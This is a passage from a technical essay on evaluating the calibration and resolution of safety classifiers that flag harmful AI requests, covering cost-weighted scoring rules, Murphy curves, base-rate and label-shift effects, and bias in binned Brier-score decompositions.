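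The numbers depend somewhat on the shape and far more on the category. The same scores remove about three-quarters of the uncertainty in one use and about a quarter in the other.

A point weights only one threshold. An interval gives no weight to thresholds outside its bounds, so B1 and B2 both score as perfectly calibrated on insults. Flores and colleagues show that their score is proper but not strictly proper. A Beta density gives every threshold some weight, but its formula determines how fast the weight falls off at the edges, whatever the developer believes about them.

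Weighting all thresholds from 0.002 to 0.02 equally also favors the lower cost ratios. Half of the weight goes to thresholds above 0.011, which correspond to ratios between 49 and 90, and the other half covers ratios from 90 to 499. Spreading the weight evenly over log-odds moves the midpoint to a ratio of 156. Flores and colleagues offer a bounded version of the logarithmic score that does this, and it seems the better choice when opinions about the ratio differ by orders of magnitude.

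The charges used here, *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss, also implicitly assume that people disagree mainly about the cost of a false alarm. That cost is ten times higher at *c* = 0.02 than at *c* = 0.002, while the cost of a miss is almost the same. In the bioweapon example, however, the disagreement was about the cost of a miss. Fixing the cost of a false alarm at $1 instead multiplies the costs at 0.002 by ten relative to those at 0.02, which shifts the average strongly toward the more worried colleagues. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores et al.) notes that such choices make no difference at a fixed cost ratio but change what "uniform uncertainty" means, and it lists the subject as under-theorized.

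The choice of interval can reverse a ranking on real data. Doctors disagree about when a woman's risk of breast cancer is high enough to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, including one they had modified to use a 2% threshold during training. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the interval from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662, and moderate changes to the bounds did not alter the ranking.

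### What common metrics assume about costs

If a developer doesn't choose a weight, the metric sets one by default. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences used accuracy, and fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules.

For each metric, Schneider and colleagues ask whether any set of weights on the cost thresholds would rank classifiers exactly as the metric does. As described earlier, the Brier score corresponds to equal weights at every threshold, and the logarithmic score to weights that grow without bound at both ends. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 0.5 threshold, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

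They call all three beliefs pathological, which seems too harsh on the logarithmic score in this setting. They object that it rewards performance where one kind of error matters very little, but a threshold of 0.002 is plausible for grave misuse. The logarithmic score gives thresholds from 0.002 to 0.02 about 1.7 times as much weight as thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, while the Brier score gives them only 6% as much.

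The more serious problem arises with probabilities closer to zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* reports that one agency's solar flare forecasts had an infinite logarithmic score, although their Brier score was better than a rival's (0.184 against 0.193). A guard that rounds a tiny probability down to 0 would also get an infinite logarithmic score if it missed a single harm that way.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, does not correspond to any belief about costs, because no set of weights can reproduce its rankings. For continuous scores, developers sort items into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of harmful items. Suppose a bin contains 20 requests and three are harmful, a share of 0.15. If the classifier raises the score of one harmless request from 0.12 to 0.18, the bin's average rises by 0.003.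 If the average was 0.147, the gap closes and ECE improves. If it was 0.150, a gap opens and ECE gets worse. But under any weights, raising the score of a harmless request can never lower the cost of decisions, whatever scores the other requests have.

To find out how much this matters, Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of classifier on each of five public data sets, using five-fold cross-validation and 100 repeats. They ranked the classifiers by each metric and by the actual cost of their decisions at thresholds drawn from Beta(2,10), then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The table shows the median τ averaged over the five data sets.

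| Metric | Implied belief about costs | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Score weighted by Beta(2,10) | Mostly ratios from 1.7 to 29 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic score | Unbounded weight at the extremes | 0.61 |
| Brier score | All thresholds equally important | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | A miss and a false alarm equally bad | 0.48 |
| ECE | None | 0.39 |

The weighted score came first on all five data sets, but it had an advantage because the test costs came from the same density as its weights. Schneider and colleagues therefore moved the peak of the test costs from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the metric, and the weighted score was still among the best. It also agreed best with profits in a credit approval study, where each customer had a different cost ratio and many ratios were far from the assumed ones. Its lead over the Brier score is modest. If there are no ties, the two averages mean that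 the weighted score orders about 85% of pairs correctly and the Brier score about 79%.

### Murphy curves

A developer can postpone choosing weights by looking at all thresholds at once. A Murphy curve plots the average loss from a classifier's decisions against the threshold *c*, where each false alarm counts as 2*c* and each miss as 2(1 − *c*). The area under the curve is the Brier score, and the height at 0.5 is the share of wrong decisions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced the current form and traces similar weather-forecasting displays back to Thompson and Brier in 1955.

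Every proper score is a weighted average of these heights, so a classifier whose curve is lower everywhere scores better under any weights, whatever the cost of a miss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* gives an example with solar flares, where the US agency's forecasts beat the Korean agency's at every threshold.

If the curves cross, which classifier scores better depends on the weights. The two calibrated classifiers from the section on Murphy's decomposition are an example. One merges the top two groups of requests under a single score, and the other merges the bottom two.

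| Cost threshold | All four groups | Top two merged | Bottom two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |
| 0.4 | 0.0100 | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |

The classifier with all four groups is never worse than either merged one, so it is a safe choice for any team. Neither merged classifier is better than the other at every cost ratio. Averaged over the grave-misuse interval, the cost is 38% higher with the bottom groups merged than with the top groups merged. Averaged over the interval for insults, it is 10% higher with the top groups merged. A team choosing between these two classifiers needs to agree on which side of the crossing its cost ratio lies, but not on the exact ratio.

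Murphy curves can also reveal faults that don't show up in a total score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) plots curves for daily thunderstorm forecasts and finds a spike in the official forecast's cost at a threshold of 28%. The spike occurred because meteorologists regularly capped their probabilities below 30%. A guard that caps its scores could produce a similar spike.

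*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) warns that these curves contain noise from the outcomes. At a threshold of 0.01, the height for the four-group classifier depends on nine missed requests, and a tenth would raise it by more than 5%. A small gap between two curves at low thresholds may therefore be due to noise.

### What an operating limit reveals

If people can't state a cost ratio, they may try to infer one from a company's existing practice. Suppose a developer allows false alarms on at most 2% of harmless requests. In the 10,000-request example, the developer can flag the two highest-scoring groups, which catches 75 harmful requests and raises 125 false alarms, or 1.3% of the 9,900 harmless requests. Adding the group that scores 0.02 would raise the false alarm rate to 9.2%, which is over the limit.

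If this limit reflects costs, the developer thinks the 0.30 group is worth flagging and the 0.02 group is not. The 0.30 group has 105 false alarms for 45 catches, so λ must be above 2.3. The 0.02 group has 784 false alarms for 16 catches, so λ must be below 49. For a classifier with continuous scores, the range shrinks to a single value,

λ = (1 − *b*) / (*b* × slope of the ROC curve at the operating point),

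where *b* is the base rate. The limit alone does not determine either quantity on the right. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful and the scores within each class stayed the same, the same 2% limit would imply a ratio between about 24 and 494. With the classifier that merges the bottom two groups, at the original base rate, it would imply a ratio between 2.3 and 391.

Companies' published figures rarely include all of this. For example, Anthropic's choice of a two-stage classifier for coding agents implies an upper limit on the ratio, but the estimate of that limit in the first section changed tenfold with the assumed base rate. The company's 85% cut in biology-related interventions is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that Anthropic now accepts more risk or that a better classifier finds the same dangerous requests with fewer false alarms.

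Flag rates are also easy to confuse with false-alarm rates. The developer above flags 2% of all requests, but its false-alarm rate is 1.3%, the share of harmless requests it flags. A limit may also be set for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the number of complaints the support team can handle. An inferred ratio is most useful as a consistency check. If a team says a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm but its operating point implies a ratio of 20, the team should find out why.

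### When a miss has no fixed cost

For the gravest harms, developers can't reliably estimate the average cost of a miss from past misses. Under the assumptions of the bioweapon example, a developer who investigated 10,000 past misses would have a 99% chance of finding that none had contributed to an attack. In that case, the average cost in the records would be close to zero, even though the true average was $100.

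The average loss may not converge as more records are added. If losses a hundred times as large are only ten times as rare, raising the largest loss considered from $100 million to $10 billion multiplies the average by about ten. With no upper limit, the average is infinite, and under the rule *c* = 1/(1 + λ) the developer would flag everything. Schneider and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the expected cost to be finite.

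A developer can set a ceiling on the loss and test several ceilings, or can limit the number of misses allowed instead of assigning a loss to them. Weighting each harm by how severe it turned out to be is not an option, because it makes the score improper.

When review capacity is limited, flagging one request can push another out of the queue. With a threshold of 0.01, the developer in the example wants to review 1,000 of the 10,000 requests. If the reviewers can handle only 200, they should take the 200 with the highest scores. The effective threshold is then between 0.02 and 0.30, even though a miss is still 99 times as bad as a false alarm. B2's miscalibration becomes harmless in this case because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

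Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures for such cases, such as the share of harmful items among the *K* highest scores. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the common metrics they examine matches this kind of selection under any belief about *K*. In their experiments, they drew the share of items to select from a density that peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 5%. The Brier score's τ averaged almost exactly zero and was negative on four of the five data sets. A metric designed for the task averaged 0.37, which is still not high. This is perhaps because, as they suggest, selecting as little as 1% may be too easy on many of the data sets, where all the classifiers pick only positive cases.

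Imperfect reviewers also change the cost ratio. If they stopped only 13.6% of dangerous items, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, flagging a harmful request would prevent only 13.6% of the damage on average. A ratio of 99 would fall to about 13.5, and the threshold for sending a request to review would rise from 0.01 to 0.07. Requests between 0.01 and 0.07 might still be worth blocking outright.

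Finally, using a fixed cost per miss means assuming that users don't react to the classifier. Catching a request is worth more if it leads the company to suspend an account that would have sent fifty others, and less if the same person gets the answer elsewhere. Harmless users who are often flagged may leave, raising the base rate of harmful requests. Malicious users may shift toward requests that the classifier scores low. If harmful requests in the lowest-scoring group of 9,000 rise from 9 to 90, replacing harmless ones, the total cost at a threshold of 0.01 rises from 1,800 units to 9,819, even though the classifier, threshold and cost ratio haven't changed. A Murphy curve computed from the old traffic would not show this increase, so the developer has to measure again after users have had time to adjust.

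## Why resolution is not a pure measure of detection ability

Many safety benchmarks contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, while deployed traffic is mostly harmless. This difference changes resolution even if the classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones equally well in both.

### One classifier at two base rates

Suppose half of the 10,000 requests were harmful instead of 1%, but the harmful and harmless requests were each spread over the four score groups in the same proportions as before. The ROC curve depends only on those proportions, so the AUC would stay at 0.939. Resolution would rise from 0.0031 to 0.1764. Much of this rise comes from the increase in uncertainty from 0.0099 to 0.25, but resolution also more than doubles as a share of uncertainty.

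| Original score | Share of all harmful requests | Share of all harmless requests | Rate of harm at a 50% base rate | Resolution / uncertainty, 1% base rate | Resolution / uncertainty, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 90.8% | 0.090 | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 7.9% | 0.669 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.30 | 45% | 1.1% | 0.977 | 12.7% | 21.0% |
| 0.60 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.993 | 17.6% | 14.7% |
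| All | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 31.1% | 70.6% |

Most of the increase comes from the bottom group. When 1% of requests are harmful, learning that a request belongs to this group lowers the probability that it is harmful from 1% to 0.1%, a drop of less than one percentage point. When half are harmful, the same information lowers the probability from 50% to 9%.

The general formula takes a few lines. Let *h* be the share of all harmful requests that fall in a group, *k* the share of all harmless ones, and *b* the base rate. The group makes up *bh* + (1 − *b*)*k* of the traffic, and its rate of harm is *f* = *bh*/(*bh* + (1 − *b*)*k*). Subtracting *b* gives

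*f* − *b* = *b*(1 − *b*)(*h* − *k*) / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*k*).

Squaring this, multiplying by the group's share of the traffic and summing gives the formula that Prati and Johari derive from Bayes' theorem:

resolution = *b*²(1 − *b*)² Σ (*h* − *k*)² / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*k*).

The values of *h* and *k* describe how well the classifier detects harm, but *b* appears throughout the formula. For the example, it gives these results:

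| Base rate | Resolution / uncertainty | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.939 |
| 1% | 31.1% | 0.939 |
| 10% | 64.9% | 0.939 |
| 50% | 70.6% | 0.939 |
| 90% | 42.7% | 0.939 |

Dividing resolution by uncertainty therefore doesn't remove its dependence on the base rate. When harm is very rare, even a few harmless requests in a high-scoring group outnumber the harmful ones, and the group stops being informative.

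The 70.6% also appeared earlier as the resolution of the repaired class-weighted score with a cost ratio of 99, because counting each harmful request 99 times is equivalent to raising the base rate from 1% to 50%. A balanced benchmark therefore gives more weight to the distinctions that matter when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, whether or not the developer intended this.

Which of two classifiers has the higher resolution can depend on the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, as shown earlier, the classifier that merges the bottom two groups has higher resolution than the one that merges the top two. At 50%, it has lower resolution (0.144 against 0.176). The order reverses at a base rate of a little over 4%.

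Other common measures also depend on the share of positive cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary of yes-or-no decisions, is 0.70 when half the cases are malignant and 0.56 when a tenth are.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

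Calibration also gets worse, because the example's scores are far too low at a 50% base rate. If misses and false alarms counted equally, a developer who kept the old scores would flag only the top group and get 35% of decisions wrong.

Bayes' rule gives a correction for scores that were calibrated at the old base rate:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm at the new base rate) / (odds of harm at the old one).

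Raising the harmful share from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, so a score of 0.02 becomes 0.669, as in the first table. With the corrected scores, the developer flags the top three groups and gets only 9% of decisions wrong. In the other direction, a score of 0.60 calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark becomes 0.015 in traffic that is 1% harmful. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) calls this correction well known and credits Saerens and colleagues, among others.

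The correction works because the odds of harm in a group equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *h*/*k*. For the top group this ratio is about 148, so a harmful request is about 148 times as likely as a harmless one to fall in that group. If the ratio stays the same, only the base-rate odds need updating.

This assumption is called label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define it as a change in how common the classes are while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. They contrast it with covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not. They consider label shift reasonable in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, because an epidemic increases the number of people with a disease without changing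 its symptoms.

The label-shift correction assumes that harmful requests look the same as before, and that harmless ones do too. Suppose the example's developer gains 10,000 more requests from a school, all in the bottom group, and 0.1% of them are harmful. The base rate falls from 1% to 0.55%, but every score is still correct, because this is covariate shift. Applying the label-shift correction anyway would lower the top score from 0.60 to 0.45, although 60% of the requests in the top group are still harmful.

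New kinds of misuse break the assumption on the harmful side. People who want a dangerous answer can reword their requests until the classifier stops flagging them, whereas the symptoms of a disease don't change in response to how doctors diagnose it.

The failure can be hard to notice. Developers rarely know the new base rate, so they may estimate it from unlabelled traffic, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do in their experiments. In the example, flagging the top two groups catches 75% of harmful requests and 1.26% of harmless ones. If the classifier flags 5% of new traffic, the base rate under label shift must be

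(0.05 − 0.0126) / (0.75 − 0.0126) = 5.1%.

Suppose that attackers find a new phrasing, and 100 requests that use it replace harmless ones in the bottom group. The true base rate doubles to 2%. The classifier still flags 200 of the 10,000 requests, so the estimate stays at 1% and the developer doesn't adjust the scores. But the bottom group is now 1.2% harmful, and a developer with a cost threshold of 0.01 should flag all of it. The AUC also falls from 0.939 to 0.70, because the ROC curve is unaffected by a change in the base rate alone, and here the kind of harmful request has changed too. To detect the change, the developer needs labels on some of the requests that the classifier let through.

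How often this happens is less clear. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested toxicity classifiers on newer or different data. Without updates, the classifiers caught 84.5% of toxic comments in the later part of one data set and 71.1% in DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote with a model in the loop to produce hard cases. Updating on selected recent examples raised these figures to 87.8% and 85.2%. The large gain on DynaHate suggests that its toxic comments looked different from the original ones, although deliberately hard cases probably overstate ordinary drift.

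*ProGuard* (2025) argues that guards built around a fixed list of harms struggle with risks outside it. However, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from a guard's training data and found that it still recognized most of them. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. So a new topic may be a fairly mild change. Users who adapt to the guard seem to be the more serious threat to the correction, and the experiment didn't include them.

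### Measures that ignore the base rate

The base rate affects all of Murphy's terms, but some measures don't depend on it. Prati and Johari call a measure skew-invariant if it stays the same when an evaluator copies each harmful item m times and each harmless item n times, for any m and n. They prove that a measure is skew-invariant exactly when it depends only on the distribution of scores within each class. The ROC curve and the AUC are both skew-invariant.

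Murphy's terms generally do not:

- Uncertainty depends on nothing but the base rate.
- Resolution changes with the base rate unless harmful and harmless items have identical score distributions, in which case it is always zero.
- Reliability also changes in general. If any score goes to both harmful and harmless items, a classifier that is perfectly calibrated at one base rate is miscalibrated at every other.

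Prati and Johari offer two class-conditional errors as alternatives. For a classifier score *s*, α is the mean of (1 − *s*)² over harmful items, and β is the mean of *s*² over harmless ones. The Brier score is their average weighted by the base rate *b*, or *b*α + (1 − *b*)β. If the scores are all 0 or 1, α is the miss rate and β is the false-alarm rate. A measure built only from *b*, α and β is skew-invariant if and only if it does not use *b*.

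For the calibrated classifier in the example, α is 0.512 and β is 0.0017. The Brier score looks so good at a low base rate because 99% of the weight is on β. For practitioners who want a summary of calibration that does not depend on the base rate, Prati and Johari recommend reporting α and β, or their sum.

But the pair doesn't measure calibration in the sense used so far. If it did, it would give a perfectly calibrated classifier zero, and this one is perfectly calibrated but gets 0.512. A classifier that scores every request 0.01 is also perfectly calibrated, and its α is 0.98. Prati and Johari acknowledge that a calibrated forecaster has non-zero errors and that the pair mixes calibration with sharpness.

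The sum α + β is worse, because it rewards miscalibration. Half of it equals the earlier class-weighted Brier score with weights that balance the two classes. That score ranked both version B1 and the inflated classifier ahead of the calibrated one, so the sum is unsuitable for choosing between classifiers or training one.

No other formula would solve this. The classifier in the example is calibrated at a base rate of 1% and miscalibrated at 50%, although the distribution of its scores within each class is the same at both base rates. A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate must have the same value in both cases, so it can't be zero for calibrated classifiers and nonzero for all others.

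Likelihood ratios can stay calibrated when the base rate changes. Instead of a probability of 0.60, the classifier could report that its top score is 148 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Under label shift, this ratio holds at any base rate, and each user can combine it with their own base rate to get a probability. Speaker-recognition systems already report their results in this form. The ratio no longer holds when the harmful requests themselves change.

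### A weak classifier or a hard task

Even at a fixed base rate, low resolution has two possible causes. The classifier may have overlooked something in the request, or the request may not contain enough information for anyone to tell. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate these with a third quantity. Besides the score *s* and the recalibrated score *f*, let *q* be the true probability of harm given everything in the input. For the Brier score,

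mean of (*s* − *y*)² = mean of (*s* − *f*)² + mean of (*f* − *q*)² + mean of *q*(1 − *q*).

The three terms are miscalibration, the information lost when the classifier compresses the input into one score, and the uncertainty that no classifier with the same input could remove. The second is called the grouping loss because it comes from giving the same score to items with different risks. It is zero only if the score retains everything in the input that helps predict harm. Under the logarithmic score, it equals the information the input provides about the outcome beyond what the classifier's score provides.

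The first term is Murphy's reliability. The other two, the grouping loss and the irreducible term, add up to uncertainty minus resolution, so Murphy's decomposition gives only their sum. In the earlier example of a calibrated constant score of 0.5, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible term is 0.09. If every item's true chance were 0.5 instead of 0.9 or 0.1, Murphy's terms and the Brier score would be the same, but the grouping loss would be zero and no classifier could do better.

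The same ambiguity exists in the 10,000 requests. The classifier gives 150 of them a score of 0.30, and 45 are harmful. Perhaps each really has a 30% chance of being harmful. Or perhaps 50 are in a language the classifier handles badly and have an 80% chance, while the other 100 have a 5% chance. The grouping loss in the second case is

0.005 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.010 × (0.05 − 0.30)² = 0.0019,

which is more than a quarter of the classifier's Brier score of 0.0068. A classifier that could read the language would remove it. Murphy's terms are identical in both cases.

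Recalibration reduces only the first of the three terms, the calibration loss. Reducing the grouping loss requires a better classifier or a richer output. The irreducible loss falls only if the classifier receives more input, such as the earlier conversation or the account's history. This loss is therefore irreducible only for a given input, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a fourth term for risk factors that the input omits.

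Nobody knows *q*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a Brier score of 0.15 can belong to a classifier with the best possible probabilities or to a poor one. To estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss, they take items with similar scores, use a decision tree to divide them into regions by the network's internal representation, and check on separate data whether the regions have different outcome rates. If they do, the classifier is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, even if it is calibrated overall. The method misses differences within a region, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the task is hard.

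Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, but little or none on ordinary photographs. Recalibration did not remove it. They also trained a language model to recognize five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers, and found evidence of grouping loss on five topics the model had not seen but not on the five it was trained on. For safety classifiers, this suggests that scores may be least reliable for individual requests when the type of misuse is new, although neither experiment involved harmful content.

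### Which comparisons are valid

Comparing the resolution of two classifiers on the same items is valid. Their uncertainty is the same, and so is their irreducible term if they read the same input. Any difference in resolution then comes entirely from grouping loss, so the classifier with higher resolution has kept more of the useful information, as measured by the chosen score.

The result still applies only to the base rate of those items, as the two merged classifiers showed. A developer with a balanced test set can estimate resolution in deployment by putting the deployment base rate and the measured values of *h* and *k* into the formula for resolution. This estimate is valid if label shift holds.

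A classifier's resolution can be compared across test sets only if they have the same base rate or the resolution is corrected to a common one. Otherwise, a developer who sees the classifier remove 71% of the uncertainty on a benchmark but 31% in production might conclude that it has deteriorated when it has not changed.

Two test sets with the same base rate may still not be comparable, because one can contain harder cases. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated two populations in which half of all outcomes were positive on average. In the first, the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with errors of up to 0.2 in either direction had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the second, the risks were bunched around 0.5, and perfect predictions of those risks scored 0.200. The worse predictions got the better,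 lower score because the task was easier. Resolution also depends on how hard the cases are, since even perfect predictions separate the second population less. Comparing scores across test sets is therefore safe only if the sets also contain a similar mix of easy and hard cases, as two random samples of the same traffic would.

When the base rates differ or the deployment rate is unknown, it is better to report the ROC curve. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) describes the curve as a complete summary in terms of quantities that the base rate can't affect, but adds that it gives little information about how many flagged items are really positive. The developer then has to supply the base rate and the costs, which together determine the slope of the curve's convex hull at the best operating point, (1 − *b*)/(*b*λ). This is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for an implied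 cost ratio.

Exact values are often unnecessary. In an example from *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, negatives are five times as common as positives, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2. If one classifier is best over that whole range, the developer can choose it without determining the exact costs.

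The whole ROC curve is more useful here than the area under it (AUC). The classifier with the top groups merged has an AUC of 0.938, and the one with the bottom groups merged has 0.870, but which one is better depends on the base rate and the cost ratio. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier with the bottom groups merged is better for cost ratios between about 0.7 and 2.3, the one with the top groups merged is better between 49 and 999, and they tie elsewhere. At a base rate of 50%, these ranges are 0.007 to 0.024 and 0.5 to 10. AUC is a reasonable summary when the curves don't cross, or when all that matters is whether a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones.

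Neither the ROC curve nor its area shows whether the current threshold still works. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that a classifier's scores can shift between two data sets while the AUC stays the same, so the best threshold on one is wrong for the other. A developer who reports a ROC curve from a benchmark therefore needs to check calibration on a labelled sample of deployment traffic as well.

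## Estimating the parts from a limited test set

In the examples so far, many requests receive each score, and the observed share of harmful requests at that score counts as the true rate. But real guards often return continuous scores, and developers can label only some of their traffic. As explained earlier, Murphy's formula is meaningless if every score is distinct, so developers have to pool requests with similar scores, and the results depend on how they pool them.

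### What binning leaves out

The usual method is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and treat each bin as a group. Ten bins of equal width would put the scores 0.001 and 0.02 in the same bin. In the example with 10,000 requests, this lowers the ordinary resolution only from 0.00308 to 0.00306, but it hides most of the error in version B2, which assigns a score of 0.005 to 800 requests with a 2% risk. Those requests share a bin with the 9,000 safest ones, and that bin has an average score of 0.0013 and a rate of harm of 0.0026. B2's reliability penalty falls from 0.000018 to 0.0000015. At a cost threshold of 0.01, the binned penalty is zero because both averages are below the threshold, although B2's error costs 800 units there.

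Ten bins with equal numbers of requests have the opposite problem. Nine would contain only scores of 0.001, and the last would merge the top three groups, which would remove 76% of the resolution. Bins of equal width in log-odds would keep all four groups separate.

Binned terms also don't add up to the Brier score if scores vary within a bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive the missing terms:

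Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + *V* − *C*.

Here *V* is the average squared difference between a score and its bin's average score. *C* is twice the average, over all items, of the score's difference from its bin's average multiplied by the outcome's difference from the bin's rate of harm. For the calibrated classifier with ten equal-width bins, *V* is 0.000027 and *C* is 0.000053. *C* minus *V* is the resolution that binning removed.

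Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific sea surface would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19. The researchers recommend including *V* and *C* in the resolution, which made it much less sensitive to bin width in their data. Siegert's method of comparing scores puts the gap between the three-term sum and the Brier score into reliability instead. Two developers who use the same bins can therefore report different values for resolution and reliability, so they need to say which convention they follow.

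Small changes to the bins can also change a reliability diagram. In a 2020 paper also titled *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted diagrams for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, from a single rainy season. The diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked very different, and the 10-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 0.25 caused by a bin with few forecasts.

### Why small samples look miscalibrated

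Even with sensible bins, chance makes a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a bin contains *m* of the *n* labelled requests, all with score *s*, and its true rate of harm is *p*. The observed share *f* varies around *p* from sample to sample, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The expected value of (*s* − *f*)² is therefore

(*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.

The reliability formula multiplies this by the bin's share of the sample, *m*/*n*, so *m* cancels in the second term. Each bin adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* too much, however many requests it contains, and the total error is

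bias of reliability = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*,

where the sum has one term for each bin. With *K* bins the bias is at most *K*/(4*n*).

The same noise pushes the observed shares apart, which inflates resolution. The inflation is slightly smaller because the formula measures distances from the sample's own base rate, which is also noisy:

bias of resolution = [Σ *p*(1 − *p*) − *b*(1 − *b*)] / *n*.

Estimated uncertainty is too low by *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*, so the three errors cancel in the total Brier score. Estimated resolution can be too low if the bins separate harmful from harmless items almost perfectly, because the sum is then close to zero. Ferro and Fricker (2012) report the same pattern and show that no unbiased decomposition exists.

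In the 10,000-request example, the sum is 0.47, so the reliability estimate is too high by 0.000047 on average, more than twice B2's true penalty of 0.000018. With 1,000 labelled requests, the bias is 0.00047, about as large as B1's true penalty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this kind of bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of items.

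Ferro and Fricker's correction estimates the bias from the data and subtracts it. For each bin, *f*(1 − *f*) × *m*/(*m* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of *p*(1 − *p*). The developer sums these estimates over the bins, divides by *n*, and subtracts the result from both reliability and resolution. The developer then adds *b*(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1), with *b* taken from the sample, to both resolution and uncertainty.

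Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets, each with 250 items and six possible scores. The true reliability was 0.034. The uncorrected estimates were 0.0032 too high on average, and the corrected ones were 0.0012 too low. The average resolution estimate went from 0.0032 too high to 0.0003 too low with the correction. But individual reliability estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012 with or without the correction, so chance variation mattered more than bias. Corrected terms can also be negative, which suggests that the sample is too small to measure them.

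The bias also makes recalibration look more effective than it is, because the estimated Brier score after recalibration, uncertainty minus resolution, is too low by Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Bröcker warned about this optimism in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012). Siegert describes an earlier method of Bröcker's that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. It predicts each item from all the others and uses the amount of smoothing that gives the lowest Brier score. A developer can choose the number of bins the same way.

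### Pooling adjacent violators

Another approach is to let the data determine the groups, on the assumption that a higher score never means a lower rate of harm. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm sorts the items by score and starts with one group per distinct score. It then merges neighboring groups whenever the lower-scoring one has a higher rate of harm, until the rate never falls as the score rises. Here is the result for six invented requests.

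| Score | Harmful | Rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | No | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | No | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1 |

The request with a score of 0.2 is harmful and the next one is not, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a rate of 1/2. That is still higher than the rate of 0 for the request at 0.5, so the algorithm adds that request to the group and the rate drops to 1/3. The other requests are already in order.

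The pooled rates serve as the recalibrated scores in Siegert's three-way comparison. The Brier score is 0.182 for the original scores, 0.111 for the pooled rates, and 0.250 for the base rate of 0.5. Reliability is therefore 0.182 − 0.111 = 0.071, and resolution is 0.250 − 0.111 = 0.139. Murphy's formula, with each request as its own group, would have given a reliability of 0.182 and a resolution of 0.250.

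Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call this the CORP decomposition, which stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based". It doesn't require choosing bins, its parts add up exactly, and neither reliability nor resolution can be negative. It works for any proper score, and a single run of the algorithm gives the pooled rates needed for every weight function. If the observed rates already rise with the score, as they do in the 10,000-request example, the CORP terms under the Brier score equal Murphy's. In Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's simulations where harm rose with the score, PAV estimated the true rates more accurately than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size.

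The drawback of CORP is that it assumes requests with higher scores are at least as likely to be harmful. The reversed classifier from the 10,000-request example violates this assumption completely, so PAV merges all the requests into one group. The classifier's CORP resolution is therefore 0, whereas its Murphy resolution is 0.00308. The CORP value is arguably better, since the reversal also counts as a failure of detection under the AUC.

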